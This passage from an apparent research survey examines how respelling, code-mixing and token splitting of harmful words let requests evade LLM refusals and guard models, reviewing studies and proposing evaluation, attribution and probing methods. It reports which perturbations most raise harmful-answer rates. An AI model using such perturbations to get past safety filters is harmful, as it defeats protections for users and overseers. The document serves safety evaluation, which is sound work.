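| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 40.9 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 11.4 | 74.3 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.1 | 1.9 | 30.4 | 12.1 |

Changes to safety-related words mattered more than changes to neutral words on every model. Changes to neutral words still mattered, and on Gemma 3 they accounted for most of what an evaluator would see after 200 attempts. The contrast was weaker when another model judged whether the answers were harmful. By that measure, safety-related words mattered more on four of the six models, the two tied on Mistral, and neutral words mattered slightly more on Qwen2.5 72B.

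The result shows where a request is sensitive to damage, but not that the tokeniser causes the damage, because a list of forbidden words would produce the same contrast without a tokeniser.

Li and colleagues also tried about 520,000 single-letter changes on four models. Every change altered the token sequence, but only 13% to 25% of them moved the refusal score by more than one point. Most token changes therefore have little effect on refusal, so explaining the filter failures requires identifying which changes have a large effect.

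Their comprehension check was less reassuring than their relevance check. Five models had to identify 20 safety-related words from their split forms, without context, and succeeded 30% to 60% of the time. The context in a whole request might help models recognise such words.

### Length and familiar pieces

Research on reasoning has gone further in separating the possible causes. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 maths problems. It solved 69.4% of the original problems, 66.2% when they were padded with neutral words, and 64.2% when keyboard typos brought them to the same token count as the padded versions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation reduces accuracy beyond the effect of added length. But a two-point difference on 500 problems could be chance, and when they swapped neighbouring letters, which fragmented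 the text just as much, accuracy was 68.2%, higher than with padding.

Their comparison of relevant and irrelevant words is more convincing. They used problems with an irrelevant sentence inserted, and misspelled either the words needed for the solution or an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the needed words were misspelled and by 2.5 points when the irrelevant ones were. The comparison resembles the one between safety-related and neutral words.

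They also compared different kinds of error on 100 maths problems with Llama 3.3 70B. Swapped letters reduced accuracy from 95% to 79%. Errors typical of scanned text fragmented the problems more than swapped letters did, but accuracy stayed at 91% to 93%. Replacing words with homophones, real words that sound the same, caused no fragmentation and left accuracy at 93% to 94%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for the damage, and that it matters whether the model has seen the pieces before. The point about the pieces fits the earlier distinction between habitual and unfamiliar splits. The conclusion about fragmentation is less secure, because homophones are both whole and familiar words, so familiarity alone could explain all three results.

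### Crossing spelling with segmentation

The experiments on refusal changed a word's spelling and its segmentation (how the tokeniser cuts it) together. A better design varies them separately. It can use a guard model's labels, so no model has to generate a harmful answer and no judge has to decide whether an answer was harmful. If the guard also gives a probability, the evaluator should record it, since the probability may fall a lot without changing the label.

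Each unsafe request appears in four versions, which differ only in the harmful word. With "market" as a harmless stand-in, they are:

- **Same spelling, usual segmentation.** The guard receives "market" as one token, as it normally would.
- **Same spelling, split.** The evaluator passes the guard the tokens "mark" and "et". The characters are unchanged.
- **Changed spelling, usual segmentation.** The guard receives a variant spelling that its tokeniser also keeps whole.
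- **Changed spelling, split.** The guard receives "markit" as "mar", "ki" and "t".

Suppose an evaluator tests 400 unsafe requests in all four versions. These miss rates are invented:

| Invented miss rates | Usual segmentation | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Same spelling | 10% | 15% |
| Changed spelling | 25% | 40% |

In the full table, splitting the word alone adds 5 points and changing its spelling alone adds 15. Doing both adds 30, which is 10 more than the two separate effects combined. Someone who compared only the ordinary word with the respelled and split one could wrongly attribute the whole 30-point rise to fragmentation.

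If fragmentation were the whole explanation, the miss rate would be about 10% in both cells of the left column and about 40% in both cells of the right. If the only problem were that the guard had never learned the new spelling, the miss rate would differ between the rows but not between the columns.

The size of the combined effect depends partly on how we measure it. Adding percentages gives a predicted miss rate of 30% in the last cell, while multiplying odds gives about 35%. Evaluators should report all four rates so readers can make either comparison.

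### Filling the difficult cells

The table's two off-diagonal cells are harder to fill than they look. To split a word without changing its spelling, the evaluator has to pass tokens directly to the guard, as Ghosh and Jyothi did with their models. This works for a guard with open weights but not for a service that accepts only text.

However, this manipulation may not be entirely separate from spelling, because the earlier results from *Broken Tokens?* suggest that a model can treat an unusual split of a correctly spelled word as a misspelling.

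To test a changed spelling that stays whole, the evaluator needs variants such as "grey" and "gray" and must check each one with the guard's own tokeniser. Variants that stay whole are usually common, so the guard may have seen them in training. If so, this cell will understate the effect of an unfamiliar spelling, and the difference between it and the last cell will overstate the effect of splitting.

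*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) describes a way to avoid forced splits. A tokeniser's vocabulary has a cut-off, and pieces on either side of it can be very similar apart from whether they are in the vocabulary. The paper compares how models treat the two groups. Models gave a string significantly more probability when it was a single token than when it was split, and the difference grew during training.

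The models were mostly small and trained on English, and they were tested on how likely they were to produce a word, not on how well they could detect it. But an evaluator could apply the same idea to a guard by comparing harmful words that narrowly made it into the guard's vocabulary with similar words that narrowly missed it.

### Four further checks

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examines guards whose judgement depends on how an answer is phrased, even when the meaning stays the same. Some labels may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the harmful word. To account for this, the evaluator should also split or respell a neutral word in the same request and subtract that effect from the effect of changing the harmful word. If splitting the harmful word adds 5 points to the miss rate and splitting a neutral word adds 1, the effect specific to the harmful word is 4 points.

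Testing safe requests alongside unsafe ones shows whether the guard has become worse at recognising harm or just less likely to flag any text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard for Russian and English, pairs harmful examples with harmless ones from the same subject area where it can, and applies the same distortions to both. In the invented table, splitting a normally spelled word lowers the share of unsafe requests that the guard flags from 90% to 85%. If the share of safe requests that it flags also falls, from 10% to 5%, the gap between the two shares is still 80 points. The guard then flags less text overall but separates safe from unsafe requests about as well as before.

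A miss by the filter matters if the guarded model can still understand the respelled request. The evaluator can check this by giving the model harmless requests with the same kinds of respelling, such as a question about the opening hours of a "markit", and seeing whether it answers correctly.

Different kinds of change to a text can be compared when they fragment it equally. If respelling turns one token into four and romanisation turns it into two, a difference in miss rates could come from the number of pieces or from the kind of change. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) measured how much random letter changes increased the number of tokens and reduced the characters per token. They then adjusted two other kinds of change to match on both measures, one that altered only the segmentation and one that imitated the sound differences between dialects.

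Letter changes and altered segmentation had different effects even when their token counts matched. Srivastava and Chiang gave Llama 2 7B further training on text with each kind of change, then tested how well a simple classifier could use the model's internal representations to identify what a user wanted in German dialects. Compared with 65.4% after training on unaltered text, the classifier's accuracy rose to 71.2% with letter changes and fell to 63.3% with altered segmentation.

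Someone evaluating a guard can apply the same principle to single words by comparing only versions in which the harmful word has the same number of tokens. Matching how rare the token sequences are in the guard's training data would be even better, if the developer makes that information available.

### A paired test

Because every request appears in every version, the evaluator can compare each one with itself. McNemar's test does this by counting only the requests whose label changes. In the invented table, the guard misses 40 of the 400 requests when the normally spelled word is whole and 60 when it is split. Suppose that the two sets overlap as follows:

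| Invented counts | Missed when split | Caught when split |
|---|---|---|
| Missed when whole | 25 | 15 |
| Caught when whole | 35 | 325 |

Fifty requests received different labels in the two versions. If splitting made no difference, we would expect about 25 changes in each direction, but here 35 went one way and 15 the other. The test statistic is

(35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 8.0.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this result is good evidence of an effect. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the versions as two separate sets of 400 requests, the corresponding statistic would be about 4.6. The paired test is stronger because it removes the variation caused by some requests being harder than others.

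If 400 requests contain only 40 different harmful words, one word that the tokeniser splits badly could affect ten results, so the results may not be independent. The evaluator should then calculate the effect for each word and check whether it holds across words.

A guard that samples its label from its probabilities may also change its answer between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times for a similar reason and found responses less consistent in languages with less data. An evaluator can avoid this variation between runs by using the guard's probability or always taking its most likely label.

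### How much of the effect passes through the split

When the evaluator can't control the segmentation, mediation analysis offers an estimate. It divides the effect of a change in written form into a part that passes through fragmentation and a part that does not. Let *T* be 0 for the standard form and 1 for the changed one, *M* the number of tokens in the harmful word, and *Y* 1 if the guard misses the request and 0 if it catches it. The simplest version fits two equations:

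*M* = *i* + *aT*

*Y* = *j* + *c′T* + *bM*

Here *i* and *j* are constants, *a* is the number of tokens the new form adds, and *b* is the increase in the miss rate for each extra token when the form stays the same. The indirect effect, which passes through fragmentation, is *a* × *b*. The direct effect is *c′*, so the total effect is *a* × *b* + *c′*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that respelling a harmful word adds two tokens to it and raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points. If each extra token is associated with a 5-point increase, fragmentation accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 points, and the other 20 come from something else.

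This calculation assumes that an extra token has the same effect in both forms. In the two-by-two table, however, splitting added 5 points with the usual spelling and 15 with the changed one. The evaluator can add a term for the combination of *T* and *M*, but fragmentation's share then has no single correct value, so reporting both values is better.

A more serious problem is that a third factor may affect both *M* and *Y*. Rare words, for example, tend to take more tokens and appear in fewer safety examples. A guard may miss these words because it was trained on too few examples of them, while the analysis wrongly attributes the failure to the number of tokens. Forced splits avoid this problem because the evaluator sets the number of tokens, regardless of how common the word is.

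Zhu and colleagues come closest to such an analysis, though they studied reasoning, not safety. Across 4,160 examples, greater fragmentation raised the odds that a correct answer became wrong (odds ratio 1.93). When they held the change in token count fixed, the ratio rose to 2.84, which suggests that the kind of pieces the text was split into mattered more than the number. But a text with more typing errors has both more damaged letters and more fragmentation, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the misspellings themselves.

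### The scripts these studies leave out

Neither of the two main studies on refusal tests a non-Latin script. Aswal and Jaiswal wrote all their Hindi in Latin letters, and Li and colleagues used only English. Their results apply to misspelled and code-mixed text in Latin script. Extending them to a request in ordinary Bengali or Arabic script requires an extra assumption, because words in those scripts may be split into many tokens but in ways that are common in the training data.

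The two-by-two design is harder to run when a guard's tokeniser already splits words into small pieces, because there is no whole-word version to compare with the split one. According to Srivastava and Chiang, Llama 2's tokeniser cuts standard Arabic into pieces averaging 1.10 characters, and random letter changes raised the count only from 5.43 to 5.48 tokens per word. Qwen's tokeniser leaves similarly little room for further splitting in Bengali and Tamil.

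The test could be run on other guards, such as IndicGuard, which is built on Gemma 3. Ghosh and Jyothi examined three models and considered it meaningful to vary the segmentation of Bengali and Tamil only on Gemma 3. An evaluator with access to IndicGuard's weights could take the native-script prompts that Kabir and colleagues published, split the harmful words into smaller tokens without changing any characters, and count how many requests the guard no longer catches.

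## What attribution methods add, and how they can mislead

A transformation test can show that a guard model misses more requests after a respelling, but not which tokens the guard relied on. Its score for "unsafe" might have dropped because the respelled word lost its effect, or because every other word lost a little of its effect. The fragmentation account predicts the first cause. Attribution methods score how much each token contributed to the output, so in principle they can distinguish the two cases.

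### Integrated gradients

The obvious way to score a token is by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the token's internal representation changed very slightly. Gradients can mislead when the output is already close to its maximum. Suppose the earlier toy classifier receives a message containing two words with a weight of +5 each. The total is −2 + 10 = 8, which gives a probability of 0.9997. A slight change to either word barely changes that probability, so both words get gradients near zero, although they are the only reason for the verdict.

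Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, they suggest a baseline in which every embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token) consists of zeros. The method moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

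IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] d*α*

Here *F* is the model's output, *i* indexes one number in the input, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient approximate the integral well enough. A token's embedding contains many numbers, so the token's score is the sum of their scores.

The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

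Σ IGᵢ(*x*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*)

The toy classifier gives a probability of 0.12 when neither word is present. The scores for the two words must therefore add up to 0.88, and since the words have equal weights, each gets 0.44.

Completeness also means that the total of the attribution scores depends on the baseline. If we chose a baseline where the classifier's probability was 0.50, the scores would add up to only 0.50. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. An evaluator can also average the scores over several baselines, so that they add up to the output minus the mean baseline output (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). A zero embedding does not correspond to any real token, so a guard's output for it may not be neutral.

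### Deleting a word instead

A simpler method is to delete a word, or replace it with a mask, and see how much the output changes. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on a moderation service that accepts only text.

In the two-word message, deleting either word leaves the probability at 0.95, so each gets a score of only 0.05. Deletion measures whether the classifier's verdict depended on a word given the rest of the message, while integrated gradients divide the credit between words that could each have produced that verdict. A guard that still flags a request without one harmful word may be relying on another, and deleting one word at a time would make both look unimportant.

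Deletion can also create text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Deleting single tokens is particularly risky because the remaining pieces can form another word. If the tokeniser cuts "markit" into "mar", "ki" and "t", deleting the middle piece leaves "mart", a real word with nearly the same meaning.

### The Hindi–English result

Aswal and Jaiswal used attribution to look for the cause of the failures they had found with respelled Hindi–English requests. They applied layer integrated gradients, which perform the same calculation on a chosen layer's output, to Llama 3 8B. For each request, they took a safe reply to the code-mixed version, typically one beginning "I cannot provide", and scored how much each token contributed to that reply. They did this at the embedding layer and at layers 1, 8 and 16.

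In the example Aswal and Jaiswal publish, the sensitive words in the English version kept high scores from the embedding layer to layer 8, and two of them kept high scores to layer 16. The code-mixed version, which left those words in English, showed a similar pattern. In the respelled version, the pieces of the sensitive words scored low. Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that fragmentation suppressed the words' importance, so the model's safety mechanism did not respond to them. This is the most direct evidence offered for the account's second premise, that the filter relied on the unsplit form.

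However, the way they selected the requests makes low scores almost inevitable. They kept only requests for which the code-mixed version produced harmful answers in at most a third of runs and the respelled version in at least half, so the respelling had made a safe reply less likely in every case. By completeness, if the baseline output stays about the same, the scores for that reply must add up to less, so some tokens had to lose score whatever the reason for the failure.

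The same selection undermines their suggestion that code-mixing alone may not be enough to get past the model's safety training, because they had picked requests for which it usually wasn't enough. Across the full set of requests, code-mixing accounted for about half of the rise in Llama 3's harmful answers.

The example also changes the language as well as the splitting. One sensitive word was misspelled, and the tokeniser cut it into two pieces. Another was replaced by a Hindi equivalent, which the tokeniser cut into five. A Hindi word in Latin letters could score low because the model's safety training rarely included it, however the tokeniser cut it. One of the words that Aswal and Jaiswal list as suppressed also kept its normal English spelling in the respelled version. If its score did fall, splitting can't be the reason.

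Scores at layers 8 and 16 are harder to interpret than those at the embedding layer because attention has already moved information between positions. The score at a word's position therefore no longer reflects that word alone. Much of a split word's meaning may have gathered at its last piece, as the earlier research on detokenisation showed.

### Small pieces of an important word

Low scores for the pieces of a word don't necessarily mean that the word has lost importance. The toy classifier shows why. For a classifier that adds up weights, integrated gradients divide the change in probability between the tokens in proportion to their weights:

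| Message contains | Score of each piece | Sum for the word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "market" as one token | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| "markit" in three pieces, before retraining | 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| "markit" in three pieces, after retraining | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

In both versions of "markit", each piece scores much lower than "market" did. Only the sum of the pieces' scores shows that the word lost importance in the second row and kept the same importance in the third, where it is split evenly among three pieces.

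Aswal and Jaiswal plotted tokens separately and discarded every score between −0.20 and 0.20. Suppose a word scores 0.60 as one token, and its respelled version has the same total score split equally across five tokens. Each token then scores 0.12, so the cut-off removes all five. The word disappears from the plot, although its total score is unchanged.

This artefact could account for the Hindi word that became five pieces. It is a weaker explanation for the misspelled word that became two, because 0.60 divided equally would leave each piece with 0.30, enough to survive the cut-off. Splitting alone could hide that word only if its total was 0.40 or less, or if its pieces had very unequal scores. The published result may therefore contain both a real loss and an artificial one, and adding up the scores of each word's pieces would show how large each loss is.

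The sum has to include negative scores and come before any cut-off. Two pieces scoring +0.30 and −0.25 would both pass the cut-off and look important, but together they contribute only 0.05.

### Words that lost score without being split

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, made a broader study of attribution. They mixed English into ten other languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Hindi, keeping about 60% of each request in the other language. One set contained 814 requests about widely recognised harms, and another had about 30 culturally specific requests for each language. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. These are the average percentages of harmful answers:

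| Model | General: English | General: code-mixed | Local: English | Local: code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 9.2 | 67.6 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8 | 49.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 84.7 |

Native speakers checked a sample of GPT-4o's judgements and disagreed with 16.7% of those in Hindi and 20.0% of those in Bengali. These error rates are high, but not high enough to explain the large increases for Phi and Mistral on the general requests.

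To see which words had become less important, the researchers calculated integrated gradients for the general requests and ranked the tokens in each by score. They gave each token the inverse of its rank, so the top token got 1 and the second got ½. A word's "saliency drift" is its inverse rank in English minus its inverse rank in the code-mixed version, so a word that falls from first to fourth place has a drift of 1 − ¼ = 0.75.

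Ranking removes differences in scale between requests, but not the effect of splitting words. Suppose a word with a score of 0.60 ranks first, ahead of words with 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. If the tokeniser cuts it into five equal pieces of 0.12, its highest-ranked piece is fourth. The word appears to have drifted by 0.75, although its total contribution is unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues do not explain how they combined the pieces of split words.

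Still, their examples suggest that something other than splitting lowered some words' importance scores. In a Hindi–English request, the score of a word translated into Hindi fell from 0.92 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of two sensitive words that stayed in English fell almost as far, from 0.87 to 0.41 and from 0.79 to 0.28, while that of the neutral word "sites" hardly changed. In a Bengali–English example, all three sensitive words whose scores fell had stayed in English. The same spelling normally produces the same tokens, so these words lost importance because of what surrounded them or because the model gave a different answer.

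The second possibility is serious because Banerjee and colleagues measured each token's influence on the answer the model actually gave. In these examples, the English scores measure influence on a refusal, while the code-mixed scores measure influence on a harmful answer. A word can matter a lot to a refusal but much less to the wording of a compliant reply. Aswal and Jaiswal avoided this problem by scoring the same safe reply in every version.

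Unlike Aswal and Jaiswal, Banerjee and colleagues also examined requests whose outcome did not change. When the answers were harmful in both versions or safe in both, the scores of sensitive words stayed fairly stable, which the researchers take as support for their explanation. But because the kind of answer also stayed the same, the comparison can't show whether scores drift because the words lose importance or because the answer changes. Banerjee and colleagues present the results mainly as word clouds and don't give the average drift for each of the three groups.

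### Replacing the harmful words

Banerjee and colleagues also tested their explanation by changing the requests. They translated only the most toxic words in the English requests and asked Mistral for a code-mixed answer. If hiding those words were enough to get past the model's safety training, the rate of harmful answers should have stayed close to the rate for fully code-mixed requests. For Bengali, it fell from 64% to 28% with one word translated and 18% with two. For Spanish, it fell from 76% to 51% and then 39%.

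Translating less toxic words had a larger effect. It produced harmful answers about 64% to 65% of the time on average, compared with 72% for full code-mixing. The researchers conclude that the context of a toxic word affects the model's refusal more than the word itself does.

This counts against a simple version of the fragmentation account. But in one published example, the Bengali replacement is milder than the English word, so in such cases the model may have given fewer harmful answers because the request was less harmful.

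The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that altering a safety-related word bypassed refusals more often than altering a neutral one. But Li and colleagues changed the spelling of one word in an English sentence, whereas Banerjee and colleagues replaced whole words with words from another language. Altering a harmful word may matter most when the rest of the sentence is in a language that the safety training covered well.

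### The right keyword, but little of the signal

Li and colleagues developed an attribution method of their own, called value-weighted attribution. It estimates how much each token pushes the model towards refusing through the attention layers. The score for token *j* is

*VW*ⱼ = Σ *a*ⱼ (*v*ⱼ · *d*),

where the sum covers every attention head in every layer. In each head, *a*ⱼ is how strongly the final position attends to token *j*, *v*ⱼ is the information that it draws from that token, and *d* is the direction that separates a refusing first word from a compliant one. The calculation takes a single run of the model, which makes it much cheaper than integrated gradients or deleting tokens one at a time.

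The method identified the main safety-related word in a request 75% of the time, but its scores accounted for only about 5% of the refusal signal, because most of that signal does not travel directly through attention. When the researchers removed tokens one at a time, the effect on the refusal score was almost unrelated to the attribution scores (rank correlation −0.053).

These results are compatible because a method can pick out the word a person would call dangerous without measuring how much the model's decision depends on it. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing single tokens, since one piece of a split word might get a high score while removing a different piece has a larger effect. Li and colleagues don't report the correlation for whole words. They use the method as a supplement and base their main conclusions on other measurements.

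### Checking whether scores are faithful

Researchers call attribution scores faithful if they reflect what the model used. To test this, they usually change the high-scoring tokens and see whether the output changes as expected. In *ICE* (2026), Basu and Chakraborty argue that this test also needs a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, because removing almost any part of a text affects the output.

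Their test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removes the rest. It calculates how much of the original result survives:

retention = (score with kept tokens − score for empty input) ÷ (score for full text − score for empty input)

In one example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78 for being positive and an empty review 0.50. With only the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72. These two words therefore retain 0.22 of the full review's 0.28 increase over the empty review, or 0.79 of it. That is higher than the retention for 92% of 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. But when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with words from different reviews instead of deleting them, retention fell to 0.39, and the chosen words beat 68% of the random sets.

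The study applied both versions of the test, deletion and replacement, to seven language models and four English tasks. With attention scores, the choice between the two changed the verdict in 5 of 28 cases. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. Across attention and gradient scores, the methods did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 cases under deletion. A method's agreement with the words people marked as important did not predict its win rate, so picking out the obvious keyword is weak evidence of faithfulness here too. The study did not test integrated gradients or safety filters.

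Heavy splitting may make attribution scores less reliable. In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) compared older single-language classifiers with multilingual ones. The more heavily the multilingual tokeniser split words relative to the single-language one, the less faithful the multilingual model's scores tended to be, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.91. Integrated gradients showed the largest differences of the five methods tested.

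Those correlations rest on only six comparisons, in English, French and Spanish, and combine two model families that differ in size and other respects. In a more informative experiment, Zhao and Aletras gave the multilingual model XLM-R the tokeniser of a French model and adapted its embeddings to match. They then measured how much the prediction weakened after removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest, compared with removing tokens ranked at random. The ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.44, where 1 means no better than random.

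The check itself may cause part of the problem, because a check that keeps a fixed percentage of tokens can keep some pieces of a heavily split word and drop others. Zhao and Aletras found no consistent difference between single-language and multilingual models on two measures that instead alter every token in proportion to its score.

Token counts alone are a poor guide to how reliable attributions are. GPT-2's tokeniser increases the length of Hindi text about eightfold, yet the model's attention scores beat random tokens in 65.4% of deletion tests on Hindi and only 15.8% on French, which the tokeniser splits much less. Basu and Chakraborty warn that the Hindi and French datasets had different content. On French text translated from English, the win rate was 37.6%, so evaluators have to check each combination of model, language and test set.

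### A protocol for guard models

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also point out that most attribution scores describe associations, and are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

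An evaluator who wants to know why a guard missed a request could therefore proceed as follows:

1. Choose one output and score it in every version of the request. For a guard that labels requests, a good choice is its raw score for "unsafe" minus its raw score for "safe".
2. Sum the scores over all the pieces of each word before ranking words or discarding small values. If a word becomes two words in another written form, sum over both.
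3. Repeat the calculation with several baselines, such as zero embeddings, padding tokens and a harmless sentence of the same length. Report the guard's output for each baseline in each written form, because a change in length can alter it.
4. Split or respell a neutral word in the same request. If this lowers the harmful word's total as much as changing the harmful word does, the loss is not specific to the harmful word.
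5. Delete whole words with high totals, then replace them with harmless words instead. Compare both results with the effect of changing random words that have the same number of tokens.
6. Include altered requests that the guard caught as well as those it missed. If the harmful word lost as much of its total in both groups, that loss does not explain the misses.

Aswal and Jaiswal warn that an attacker could use attribution scores to find which words to alter. Evaluators should therefore publish averages and keep word-level results for real harmful requests private.

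The totals can then show where a fall in the guard's score came from. Suppose a guard flags a request when its raw score is above zero. The original request gets 3.0, the respelled version gets −0.5 and the baseline gets −3.0 in both cases. By completeness, the word totals add up to 6.0 for the original and 2.5 for the respelled version. Here are two invented ways in which the difference of 3.5 could arise:

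| Invented totals | Original | Respelled, first pattern | Respelled, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| All other words | 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the first pattern, the harmful word accounts for 80% of the fall, as the fragmentation explanation predicts. In the second, it accounts for only 17%, so the evaluator should look for a problem with the rest of the sentence, such as an unfamiliar language or style.

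The first pattern doesn't prove that splitting caused the miss, because an unfamiliar spelling or a Hindi synonym could also produce it. To check, the evaluator can calculate the same totals for the version in the two-by-two design that forces a split but keeps the usual spelling. If the harmful word keeps most of its total there and loses it only when the spelling changes, the spelling explains the miss better than the split.

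## Where the warning signal is lost inside the model

Attribution scores relate the words of a request to the model's output but don't show what happens in between. If the pieces of a respelled word score low, the model may have failed to recognise the word's meaning, or it may have recognised the meaning but failed to act on it. The fragmentation account depends on the second explanation, because it assumes that the guarded model understands the request. To distinguish the two, researchers read and sometimes change the activations that each layer passes to the next.

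### Reading activations and replacing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 messages about markets and 100 about the weather through a model and records one activation at layer 10 for each message (real probes use thousands). The activation is close to 3 for market messages and close to 1 for weather messages, so a probe that answers "market" whenever the activation is above 2 is nearly always right. The evaluator then applies the probe, without retraining it, to messages that contain "markit". If the activation is still close to 3, layer 10 represents the misspelled word much as it represents the normal one. If it is close to 1, the information is either missing at that layer or stored in a form that the probe can't read.

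A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but the model might not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. The evaluator runs the model on a normal request and on an altered one, copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. The share of the original result that returns is

restoration = (patched score − altered score) ÷ (normal score − altered score).

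Suppose a model's score for refusing is 10 on the normal request and −2 on the altered one. If patching layer 20 raises the second score to 4, it restores (4 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2) = 0.5 of the difference.

### Respelled requests in Llama 3 8B

Aswal and Jaiswal trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3 8B to tell their harmful English requests from harmless ones, using activations averaged over all the tokens in a request. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to respelled Hindi–English versions of both groups. The groups were the same size, so guessing would score 0.50.

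| Layers | Accuracy on English | Accuracy on respelled text |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |
| 7 to 17 | about 0.99 | about 0.99 |
| 24 to 32 | about 0.99 | about 0.50 |

In Aswal and Jaiswal's interpretation, the model starts with unfamiliar text fragments and recovers their meaning by the middle layers, but fails to carry that meaning into the later layers, where earlier research located refusal. The fragmentation account would predict this pattern in a model that processes a request's meaning correctly but still answers it.

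But an accuracy of 0.50 doesn't show that the later layers have lost the information. In the market example, suppose respelling lowers the number from 3 to 1.5 for market messages and from 1 to 0.5 for the others. The probe would label every message "weather" and score 0.50, although a lower threshold would still separate the two groups easily. Aswal and Jaiswal also give no probe results for the code-mixed requests before respelling, so the switch to Hindi alone might have caused the fall.

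The harmless requests are a more serious problem, because a probe could separate them from the harmful ones by topic or style without detecting harm. Aswal and Jaiswal took the harmful requests from collections of dangerous questions and rewrote them by hand. They took the harmless ones from Dolly, a collection of general instructions, and used a fine-tuned model to rewrite them. Separating the two groups seems easy, because accuracy in English was already about 0.99 at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet processed anything and the averaged activations are little more than a list of the request's tokens. The 0.99 at layers 7 to 17 is therefore fair evidence that the model recovered what the respelled requests were about, but weaker evidence that it registered them as dangerous.

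### Harm or topic

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. They trained probes on Qwen2.5 7B's activations for English prompts and applied them to machine translations in nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were unrelated everyday instructions. In the hard test, all the prompts came from XSTest, where harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, are worded like harmful ones.

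They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

| Language (script) | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.997 |
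| French (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu (Telugu) | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic (Ge'ez) | 0.977 | 0.561 |

On the hard test, the model's accuracy at recognising harm in Amharic was close to chance. It did almost as well in Amharic as in English on the easy test, so an evaluator who used only that test would miss the problem. Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, gave similar results. Script does not explain the pattern, since Swahili, which is written in Latin letters, scored about the same as Telugu.

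The size of the fall is less certain. Balani and Panda report each test at the layer where the English probe worked best, layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. If probes transfer less well between languages at late layers, whatever the prompts, as the Llama 3 result suggests they might, some of the fall comes from the change of layer. Balani and Panda also describe the XSTest prompts with harmful labels as safe requests in one sentence, though this looks like a slip.

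Translation errors could also affect the results. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and found that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, yet AUROC fell five to ten times as far for Telugu as for the other two. However, this check would miss the errors most likely to affect XSTest. If a translator turns "kill a process" into a Telugu phrase about killing a person, the prompt no longer sounds harmless, but the verb still translates back as "kill".

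They also counted the tokens each language needs per word of the English original. Languages with higher counts had larger falls in AUROC on both models (correlations of 0.59 for Qwen2.5 and 0.72 for Aya). The relationship was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for translation quality and the amount of data available for each language, which is unsurprising with only nine languages. Hindi is the most informative case because Qwen2.5 splits it about as heavily as Amharic (5.34 and 5.16 tokens per English word), yet the AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic. As in the earlier study of agreement with users, heavy splitting seems to have done little damage in Hindi.

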